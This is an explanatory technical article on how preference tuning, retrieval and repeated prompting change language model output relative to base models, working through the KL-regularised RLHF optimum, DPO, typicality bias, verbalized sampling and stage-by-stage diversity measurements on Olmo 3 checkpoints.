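# How retrieval, preference tuning and repeated prompting change language model behaviour relative to base models

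## What is a base model, and what do the three additions change?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a vast collection of documents, mostly web pages, to predict what comes next from the text so far. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a *base model*. Few people outside research use one directly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on *tuned models*, which are base models trained further to act as assistants. Many of these systems also retrieve documents when asked a question, and people and programs often prompt them repeatedly, either to get several answers to one question or to revise an earlier answer. Each of these three additions changes the text the model produces. Much of what researchers know about language models comes from studying base models, so it matters which of those findings still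 hold after the additions.

### Predicting the next token

A model predicts *tokens*, chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide to language models for researchers. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In Barolo's example, a model that has just read "The study found that" might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

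The probability of a whole text is the product of these predictions:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens and the bar means "given". The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over texts, so a network that predicts single tokens well also models whole documents well. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to give the real next token a higher probability. The loss at each position is −log P(real next token), so truth affects the loss only to the extent that it makes text more predictable.

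To write, the model predicts, a program picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model predicts again, until it produces a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. How the program picks is a separate choice. It can always take the likeliest token (greedy decoding), which tends to give dull and repetitive text. More often it draws at random, after reshaping the probabilities with a *temperature* T:

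P_T(i) = P(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ P(j)^(1/T)

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At T = 1 these stay the same. At T = 0.6 they become about 73%, 23% and 4%, and at T = 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. The lower the temperature, the more probability goes to the most likely token. Two other settings remove unlikely tokens: top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens that together make up a share p of the probability. The program draws from the distribution the model learned only when T = 1 and neither cut-off is used.

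### Where each addition acts

P_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ produces output y after prompt x. Preference tuning, like every other kind of further training, changes θ. The new behaviour is then present in every conversation, whatever the prompt.

Retrieval-augmented generation leaves θ alone and changes x. A program searches a collection for documents that match the question and puts them into the prompt, so that the model computes P_θ(y | x, d), with d for the documents. Without them the model has only its *parametric knowledge*, what it can state from its weights, and this has a date on it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Barolo notes, with training data that stopped in September 2024. Anything newer has to come in through the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can process at once. (Another design mixes a second probability distribution,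 computed from stored text, into the model's output.)

Repeated prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, but the term covers two very different practices. One is to sample many answers to a single prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 outputs per prompt from each model they studied. All 16 come from the same distribution, P_θ(y | x), so sampling helps describe the distribution without changing it. The other practice is to include an output in the next prompt, as when a user asks for a second draft. The second answer then comes from P_θ(y₂ | x, y₁), and the third may depend on both earlier answers, so the distribution can change each round.

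### From base model to assistant

The further training usually runs in stages, and most recipes start with *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers train the model on example prompts with good answers. The model still predicts the next token, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025, *Position*). Each example is formatted with a *chat template*, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's and the assistant's turns begin. Developers do not expect these markers to appear in the pretraining text. In the fine-tuning data, a successful reply always follows the assistant's marker, so the marker becomes a strong cue for helpful prose.

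*Preference tuning* trains a language model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its sampled answers receive a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the stored pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a reward model or sampling. Many developers now use another language model instead of people to judge which answer is better.

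*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* uses an automatic check instead of preference judgments. The model attempts a sum or writes a piece of code, a program tests the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats all these methods as parts of one toolkit, and developers combine them freely.

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates how much data each training stage can use. Karouzos and colleagues report that its 7-billion-parameter base model was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, then "mid-trained" on a selected mix of 100 billion tokens. The reasoning version is further trained on about 2.3 million fine-tuning examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Another version, RL-Zero, skips the fine-tuning and preference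 stages and applies reinforcement learning to the base model.

### One prompt, four set-ups

Given the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, completes it with George W. Bush, then adds that the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush and that John McCain was a senator from Arizona. Lambert uses this output in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the slides that accompany the RLHF Book textbook. The output is a good continuation, since many documents list who held which office in a given year, and is odd only as an answer.

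Lambert gives the same prompt to Tülu 3 405B, a tuned version of that base model, and it answers the implied question. Both models can supply the fact, and they differ mostly in what follows it. To illustrate with invented numbers, the base model might assign "George" a probability of 85% and, once the name is complete, assign 2% to ending the text there. The tuned model might assign "George" 95% and be almost certain to stop after a sentence or two.

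If a search program finds a short biography of Bush, with the dates of both terms, and places it before the question, the tuned model's weights stay the same, but the probability of "George" might rise to 99% (again an illustrative figure). The answer is also likely to include the dates, because the model can copy them from the biography. If the search had instead returned a page from a novel in which Al Gore won the 2000 election, the probability of "Al" might have risen from a fraction of a percent to 30%, again without any change to the model.

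Last, a user asks the tuned model to check its answer and improve it. The prompt now contains the question, the first answer and this request. The first answer makes the model more likely to give the same name again. The request makes it less likely to, because in ordinary writing people tend to ask for a check when something looks wrong. The model might add the dates and a remark about the 2004 election, or it might abandon a correct answer, though this is rare with such a familiar fact.

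### Why the comparisons are hard

To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers want a *matched pair*, meaning a base model and a tuned model made from it, tested under the same conditions. This is difficult because the two models suit different prompt formats. If both get plain text, the tuned model lacks the template it was trained with. If both get the template, the base model's prompt contains markers it hasn't learned to use. If each gets the format that suits it, the format varies along with the weights. An example in lecture slides from the University of Washington has this last problem. The pretrained model gets the question "What is 2+2?" with "Q:" and "A:" around it. It answers "Four", adds that the result becomes 0 when you differentiate it, and drifts into a question in Chinese about catching up with light. The tuned model gets the question without those labels and gives only the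 sum.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts and compared the continuations with the originals. The base models continued the text, but the tuned models tended to summarise it, rate it or answer questions in it, so the researchers had to add a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the conversation) asking for more text in the same style. Any difference they then found between base and tuned models therefore reflects the combined effect of the tuning and the system prompt.

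Sampling settings raise a similar difficulty. The recommended temperature for the Olmo 3 base model is 1.0, but Karouzos and colleagues ran every model at 0.6, with top-p at 0.95, to keep the comparison controlled. This choice is defensible, but it sharpens the base model's distribution, so any measured gap in variety is probably smaller than it would be at the base model's recommended temperature.

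Comparing only the first and last models in a training chain doesn't reveal which stage caused a change, and the sequence of stages may not be the obvious one. For instance, Olmo 3's ordinary assistant is fine-tuned from the reasoning version rather than directly from the base model, so it inherits the effects of the reasoning version's fine-tuning. Olmo 3 is valuable to researchers because the institute released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after every stage.

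Chan and colleagues raise the more basic doubt that a base model may not be attempting the task. Textbooks contain wrong answers followed by an explanation of the mistake, so a wrong answer can be an excellent prediction of the next text. They gave 13 base models 7,600 prompts of the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and 7,600 in which the second sentence was "Sam made dinner." It follows from the first form that Sam made dinner, but it does not follow from the second that Ann had lunch. Most of the models completed most prompts of both kinds with the clause that had not yet been repeated, whether or not it followed. Chan and colleagues argue that base models' errors are therefore weak evidence about reasoning, and that researchers should not assume the errors persist after tuning.

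The warning seems right, though the experiment supports only half of it. The experiment included no tuned models, so it cannot show that tuning removes the pattern, and any writer continuing a text that breaks off at "Therefore," would more or less have to supply a conclusion. Chan and colleagues also concede that base models' scores on reasoning tests often correlate with their scores after tuning. So findings do sometimes carry over, but one has to check whether they do.

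### What still counts as a base model

A base model is usually defined as one that has had pretraining and nothing else. This definition doesn't specify what the pretraining text contains, and that has changed. Developers often mix in questions with worked answers, and the web itself now contains a lot of chatbot text. Milička and colleagues therefore value davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, which they compare to "pre-nuclear steel", metal made before atomic tests contaminated the supply. They note that training on other models' output cannot be ruled out for newer base models such as Llama's.

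Arcee AI, an American start-up, reflects the distinction in its product names. It began releasing its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large models on 27 January 2026, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026). The company wrote in its announcement, *Trinity Large*, that most "base" releases include some instruction data, so it published two base models. "Base" is the model after all 17 trillion tokens of pretraining. It had not yet undergone instruction tuning, according to its model card, *Trinity-Large-Base*, but it may still have seen instructions during pretraining. "TrueBase" is a checkpoint from the same run at 10 trillion tokens, with no instruction data.

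Even TrueBase was probably trained on some machine-written text. The full dataset includes over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, largely rephrasings of existing material, and the phases after TrueBase add only 7 trillion tokens in total. If the run used each synthetic token once, TrueBase was trained on more than a trillion of them. Comparing the two checkpoints also doesn't isolate the effect of instruction data, because, unlike TrueBase, "Base" had 70% more training and a final phase of progressively smaller weight updates.

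Outsiders cannot access the base models behind the most widely used systems. Lambert (2026) observes in *Open Language Models* that Claude and GPT are available only through their makers' interfaces. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-3 base models with davinci-002 and the smaller babbage-002 in January 2024, it had no plans to offer new models publicly through the interface that served them. OpenAI's *Deprecations* later listed 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for both, and by November it no longer included them among upcoming retirements.

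Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fill part of the gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on a widely used capability index were closed and the next four were open. But none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined came with its full data recipe, so outsiders can seldom check how much instruction-like text a base model was trained on. The fully documented models are mostly small. On 2 December 2026, for example, the European consortium OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B, a nine-billion-parameter base model, with intermediate checkpoints, training logs and the data for the main phase. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reported that the data for the final phase, where developers often put their most selected material, had not yet been released.

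Researchers who cannot reconstruct a company's tuning can do their own. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), a study of how training documents shape a model's beliefs, uses Alibaba's Qwen3-14B Base rather than the official tuned version, because the team could not have replicated the official tuning. They ran their own instruction tuning on 200,000 examples. This gives them control over every step between the base and tuned models, but the result is a research model with much lighter training than the assistants people use.

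## Why would training on preferences narrow a model's output?

Preference-tuned models tend to give less varied answers than their base models, though nobody designs preference tuning to do this. Some researchers attribute this to the objective that the training maximises, and others to the tastes of the people who compare the answers. Both explanations depend on a formula for the model that preference tuning would produce if it worked perfectly.

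### The objective and its optimum

In RLHF, developers want high-reward answers from a model that stays close to a frozen copy of its starting point, the *reference model*. In practice this is usually a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, though theoretical papers often use the base model. Write P_ref(y | x) for the probability it gives answer y after prompt x, P(y | x) for the model in training, and r(x, y) for the reward. The training maximises

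J(P) = E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(P ‖ P_ref)

E is the average over answers sampled from P. The KL divergence is the average of log P(y | x) − log P_ref(y | x) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. β sets how strongly the objective penalises that difference.

The best possible P takes only a few lines to find. Put the definition of the KL divergence into J and take out the factor −β:

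J(P) = −β × E[log P(y | x) − log P_ref(y | x) − r(x, y)/β]

The last two terms are minus the logarithm of P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Summed over all answers, this product does not generally come to 1, so divide it by its sum, Z(x), to get a proper distribution:

P*(y | x) = P_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

J(P) = −β × KL(P ‖ P*) + β log Z(x)

Training cannot change the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so J is highest when P equals P*. Maximising reward under a KL penalty therefore means matching P*, which the reference model, the rewards and β determine in advance.

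### What happens to the odds

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels:

P*(A) / P*(B) = P_ref(A) / P_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to tell either of two jokes, and the reward model scores them 0.8 and 0.7. At β = 0.1, the higher-scoring joke becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.01 the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and at β = 0.001 it is above 10⁴³. At these two smaller values, the tuned model almost always tells the higher-scoring joke, even if the people whose preferences trained the reward model would have been happy with either.

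When two answers have equal rewards, as all correct answers do when a program marks them right or wrong, the exponential is 1 and the odds between them stay where the reference model had them. Suppose the reference model gives one correct proof a probability of 3%, another 0.2%, and wrong proofs the remaining 96.8%. With a reward of 1 for correct proofs, 0 for wrong ones and β = 0.1, the optimum gives the common proof 93.6% and the rare one 6.2%. Both are now much more likely, but the odds between them are still 15 to 1. Lowering β further can't raise the rare proof's probability much, because it can never exceed one sixteenth.

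DPO aims at the same optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper in which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method, turns the formula round to express the reward through the model:

r(x, y) = β log(P*(y | x) / P_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

RLHF usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The subtraction removes Z(x), which nobody could compute anyway. What remains depends only on the two models' probabilities, so developers can fit it directly to the stored pairs, with y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one:

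loss = −log σ(β log(P(y_w | x) / P_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(P(y_l | x) / P_ref(y_l | x)))

If the comparisons are plentiful, cover the possible answers and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the best fit is P*. Real datasets are sparser. If a pair of answers appears only once, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the winner and the loser widens, so the result also depends on when developers stop training.

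### Is the target itself too narrow?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues from this formula that developers usually specify a narrow target without meaning to. When β is small, even small differences in reward put nearly all the probability on the top-scoring answer. Answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model, so the most likely one keeps its lead. More computing power or a better algorithm would not help, since either would only bring the model closer to the target, P*.

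GX-Chen and colleagues reject the popular explanation that the direction of the KL divergence causes the narrowing. The penalty in J is a "reverse" KL because it averages over the trained model's own answers, and textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking. If you use it to fit a single bell curve to data with two humps, the curve ends up on one of them. The researchers point out that this happens because a bell curve has only one hump. A language model can represent many, so it can match a varied target if it is given one. They also derive the target for a "forward" KL penalty, which averages over the reference model's answers, and find that it can be just as narrow.

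When rewards and starting probabilities both differ, β determines which answer ends up more likely. In one of their simulations, the reference model gives about 1.7% to an answer with a reward of 0.75 and about 0.26% to an answer with a reward of 1. The two become equally likely at β ≈ 0.132. At 0.15 the lower-reward answer is slightly more likely. At 0.10 the higher-reward answer is nearly twice as likely as the other, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely. Both answers remain common only within a fairly small range of β, and a real task has thousands of answers to balance with one setting.

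Their simplest language-model experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, to output either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula doesn't quite predict this, because P* keeps the starting odds when rewards are equal. Unless those odds were already extreme, the runs narrowed the output more than P* would.

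GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target by raising the reward of good answers that are unlikely under the reference model. For every answer y above a quality threshold, the new reward is r(z) + β(log P_ref(z) − log P_ref(y)), where z is the most likely of the good answers. The two P_ref(y) terms then cancel in the formula for P*, so all good answers become equally probable. With this change, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

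The results on open-ended chat questions were less clear. Qwen3-1.7B gave 4.0 distinct answers on average before training, 3.9 or 4.0 after two ordinary kinds of reinforcement learning, and 4.1 or 4.6 with the modified reward, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. A separate score for differences in meaning fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 under every method. Ordinary training barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so training toward a narrow target doesn't always make a model's output narrow by the time training stops.

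### Do common answers win because the model samples them more?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a reason why runs might go past the target. They study the path of training rather than its end point, and they blame expected return, the E[r(x, y)] in the objective. A model samples its common answers more often than its rare ones, so common answers collect more updates even when they are no better. For a simplified model that chooses among fixed outcomes, with one adjustable score for each, they derive

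d/dt log(p_A / p_B) = p_A a_A − p_B a_B

Here p is an outcome's probability and a is its *advantage*, its reward minus the current average. Suppose A and B are both correct and earn a reward of 1, with probabilities of 30% and 10%, and every other outcome is wrong and earns 0. The average reward is 0.4, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.6. The right-hand side is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12, so A's lead over B grows even though both earn the same reward.

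Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected return, with or without a KL penalty, but this claim is too strong. Once the wrong answers are gone, every split between A and B earns the same expected return, so the drift comes from how gradient ascent maximises the objective. The drift also slows as errors disappear, because both advantages shrink towards zero. The derivation also has no KL term. Adding one makes P* the only optimum, and the penalty then pushes the odds back towards their reference value. If β is small, though, that push is weak and training may end long before it has much effect. The mechanism is therefore a plausible explanation for the runs that produced only 1s.

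Their remedy, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each reward by the share of sampled answers with the same outcome, so the reward for an outcome found in a tenth of the samples is multiplied by ten. In one test, a program moves through a grid to either of two equally rewarded endpoints, with 35 paths to one and 7 to the other. After ordinary training, nearly every attempt ended at the endpoint with more paths, even with a bonus for randomness, while training with scaled rewards kept the program reaching both at comparable rates.

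Sinha and colleagues also trained Gemma-3 4B Instruct, a small tuned model from Google, on puzzles with many valid solutions. After ordinary training, its samples covered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid block structures and 9.5% of the valid logical formulas. With scaling, the figures were 44%, 90% and 61%. Both versions had a KL penalty, so in these runs the penalty alone was not enough to produce wide coverage. However, the method relies on counting identical outcomes, which is easy for small puzzles but hard for essays, where no two samples match.

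### Every answer remains possible

In KL-penalised training, P* gives a positive probability to every answer that the reference model could produce, because an exponential is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) proves this and concludes that a KL penalty prevents a model from collapsing to a deterministic or "low-support" distribution.

The proof is sound, and it rules out collapse in the strict sense, where some answers have a probability of exactly zero. But it sets no minimum above zero, so an answer's probability could be one in 22,000 or even one in 10⁴³, which is too unlikely for anyone ever to sample. Juneja and colleagues note that the optimum concentrates on the best answers as the penalty's coefficient approaches zero. Language models also give every token a positive probability with or without a penalty, so the guarantee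 adds little to what the architecture already provides.

It also describes only the optimum of an objective with a KL term. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, current practice is to give that term a small fixed weight, β, and many recipes with verifiable rewards omit it. Even if a rare answer survives training, a top-p cut-off can remove one of its tokens during sampling. Someone who wants twenty different stories needs the less common ones to retain enough probability, which depends on β and the rewards.

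### Annotators prefer typical text

If good answers all received equal rewards, perfect training would keep the reference model's mix of them. But if annotators score common answers higher than equally good unusual ones, even perfect training narrows the mix. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators do favour common answers, and call this tendency *typicality bias*. They draw on psychological research which found that people like things they have met before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

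Their model of the reward adds a bonus for text that the reference model finds likely:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log P_ref(y | x)

The term r_true is the answer's real merit and α is the strength of the bias. (Zhang and colleagues include a noise term too, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels.) Dividing by β and taking the exponential gives

exp(r(x, y)/β) = exp(r_true(x, y)/β) × P_ref(y | x)^(α/β)

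P* contains one more factor of P_ref, so the exponents add up:

P*(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". When α is positive, the exponent on P_ref is above 1, which favours answers that were already likely. If two equally good answers have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and α/β is 3, the exponent is 4. Raising the probabilities to that power gives about 0.130 and 0.026, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.84 and 0.16. Odds of 1.5 to 1 therefore become about 5 to 1, and odds of 9 to 1 would become more than 6,500 to 1. Among equally good answers, the effect is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.25, except that it applies to whole answers rather than single tokens.

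To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the answer with the higher likelihood under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. An advantage of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%. In four other preference datasets, base models gave the preferred answer the higher likelihood in 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. GPT-4, rather than people, judged the answers in one of those four datasets.

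These results show that preferred text tends to be typical. They are weaker evidence that annotators reward typicality for its own sake, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the clearer one may well be both more helpful and more predictable. Annotators may also prefer particular words, which overall likelihood measures poorly.

The value 0.57 also can't go directly into the exponent, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens each, 0.57 on the average corresponds to 0.0057 on the total. The exponent would then be about 1.06 at β = 0.1 and 1.57 at β = 0.01, and the ratio of 3 in the example would require a β of about 0.002. The bias in a real training run could therefore range from negligible to severe, depending on β and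 the length of the answers.

Collecting more comparisons would not remove the annotators' preference for conventional answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that a perfectly estimated reward would still contain this preference.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. *Verbalized sampling* replaces a request such as "Tell me a joke about coffee" with a request for five jokes and their probabilities. They reason that a collapsed model returns the most typical response to any prompt, so a request for one joke produces the most typical joke. When the prompt asks for a distribution, the most typical response is itself a distribution, which may resemble the one the base model learned.

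They prove that a response listing possible answers with their probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution if the model states those probabilities accurately. In experiments, models repeatedly asked to name a US state kept answering California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet instead listed the states with probabilities, its average probabilities over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

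On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, measured by how far apart their meanings were. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and included plain lists without probabilities:

| Task | Single answers | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
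| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

The extra variety also helped in other tasks. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, the donations came closer to those of real people. On questions with many right answers, the models gave more of them and still made almost no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues had models write 1,000 mathematics problems and fine-tuned smaller models on them. The smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests before this training, 30.6% after training on problems requested directly, 34.3% on those requested as plain lists and 36.1% on those produced with verbalized sampling.

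The method is slower because the model writes five answers instead of one, and it sometimes made smaller models' writing worse. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

When the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 was tested on the poem task, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, while verbalized sampling kept it at around 30% throughout. Most of the loss came before any preference tuning, so annotators' preferences between answers cannot explain that part. The further fall after DPO is consistent with typicality bias, but equally consistent with a narrow target. Supervised fine-tuning does not always reduce diversity. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, it could raise or lower diversity towards that of the target data, depending on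 the model and the dataset.

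## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training?

In the Tülu 3 poem test, most of the variety disappeared before preference tuning began. People can easily blame the wrong stage for such a loss, as they did in one of the first cases that drew attention to the problem.

### A collapse without RLHF

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus described the behaviour of OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", the model gave very similar responses each time, even at temperature 1, all to say that the question has no one definitive answer. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, it strongly favoured 97. Janus attributed this behaviour to RLHF, and had discussed it with dozens of people over several months without anyone disputing that explanation.

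It then emerged that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. It had used a method it called FeedME, which was supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given 7 out of 7. Janus corrected the post and changed its title. RLHF may still be an indirect cause, because the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those had gone through RLHF, fine-tuning on their outputs may have copied a narrowness that RLHF produced.

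OpenAI did use RLHF on the next model, text-davinci-003, but in a later comparison its outputs did not concentrate on 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's next-token probabilities were not consistently more spread out than those of either tuned model. However, at least one experienced user found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than its predecessor's.

An early RLHF model became known for stories that always ended in a wedding party. Such a model may still have many plausible next words at every step. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

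### The first controlled comparison

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared the training stages under controlled conditions in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They used models built on LLaMA 7B, an early open-weight base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts and follow instructions. For each task, they had a supervised fine-tuned model and an RLHF model that started from it. They sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts at temperature 1.

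RLHF substantially reduced variety among outputs to the same prompt. It also reduced variety among outputs to different prompts, though by less, which suggests that RLHF models write more uniformly whatever the prompt. However, they performed better than the fine-tuned models on prompts unlike those in training.

Kirk and colleagues measured the loss of variety relative to the supervised fine-tuned model rather than the base model, so their main comparison leaves out any variety already lost in supervised fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that they found a loss in summarisation but no meaningful difference in instruction following. A possible reason is that the fine-tuned model for instruction following was trained on answers written by text-davinci-003. If RLHF had already made those answers uniform, the fine-tuned model had less variety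 to lose.

In *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) later applied RLHF to other model families, Llama and Qwen, and also saw less variety in most of their tests. Some of the starting models were already tuned assistants, so their loss of variety again came on top of earlier losses.

### Four ways to measure variety

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety at every stage of Olmo 3's training, starting with the base model. They used Kirk and colleagues' three measures and added a fourth. Each measure gives a single score to the set of 16 answers to a prompt.

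*Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams* (EAD) measures variety of wording. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the score rises with the number of different n-grams in the set. Longer answers contain more of them by chance, so the formula divides by the number to expect from random draws:

EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

T is the total number of n-grams, U is the number of distinct n-grams and V is the vocabulary size. The final score is the average of the results for n from 1 to 5.

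The *SBERT* score measures variety of meaning. A small neural network called Sentence-BERT converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Texts with similar meanings get similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is 1 minus the average cosine over all pairs of answers, so 0 means the network gives every answer the same direction.

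The *NLI* score (for natural language inference) measures logical variety. A classifier estimates the probability that one answer implies another and the probability that it contradicts the other. The score is 1 minus the average amount by which the first probability exceeds the second. Answers that imply each other score near 0, unrelated ones score about 1, and a score above 1 means contradiction is more likely than implication on average.

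The *Vendi score* converts similarities into an effective number of different answers. The 16 answers form a 16-by-16 table of cosines. Dividing the table by 16 gives eigenvalues λ₁ to λ₁₆ that add up to 1, and the score is

VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score is 1 for sixteen identical answers and 16 for sixteen answers whose embeddings are at right angles to each other. If every pair of answers has a cosine of 0.88, one eigenvalue is 0.8875, the other fifteen are 0.0075 each, and the score is about 1.9. The answers don't fall into two groups, though, because all sixteen are equally far apart. The Vendi score uses the same embeddings as the SBERT score, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation.

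### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested the base model, three checkpoints of the reasoning version (Think), three of the ordinary assistant (Instruct), and six RL-Zero models, trained by reinforcement learning alone. The 15 tasks covered summarisation, programming, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. On average, the SBERT score after each stage was the following share of the base model's:

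| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

The Think model lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning and another 4% during DPO, then regained 4% during reinforcement learning. The Instruct model lost 38% of the base model's variety during supervised fine-tuning, another 23% during DPO and 5% during reinforcement learning. The average SBERT score was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for the final Think model and 0.11 for the final Instruct model.

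Instruct's 38% loss of variety relative to the base model came from the earlier fine-tuning of Think, the model Instruct starts from. Instruct's own fine-tuning raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%, restoring about two-fifths of what the earlier fine-tuning had removed. We cannot tell from these models how fine-tuning the base model directly on the Instruct data would have affected its variety.

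Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the sources of the training examples. Think was trained on reasoning traces and answers from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct data came from several sources, including three generations of GPT models. They also argue that DPO reduced Think's variety only slightly because little remained by that stage. This explains some of the gap but not all of it, because DPO also removed a smaller share of Think's remaining variety, about 10% compared with 37% for Instruct. The two models' preference data differed too. The explanation based on training sources is plausible, but testing it would require fine-tuning the same base model on answers from two teachers and then from many, with everything else held fixed.

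Losses differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Think's loss in fine-tuning ranged from 45% on IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable requirements such as a word limit, to 80% on XSum, which asks for summaries of news articles. On GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems, Instruct became more varied during DPO and then lost 37% of the base model's variety during reinforcement learning. The stage that causes the loss can therefore differ between tasks, even within one model.

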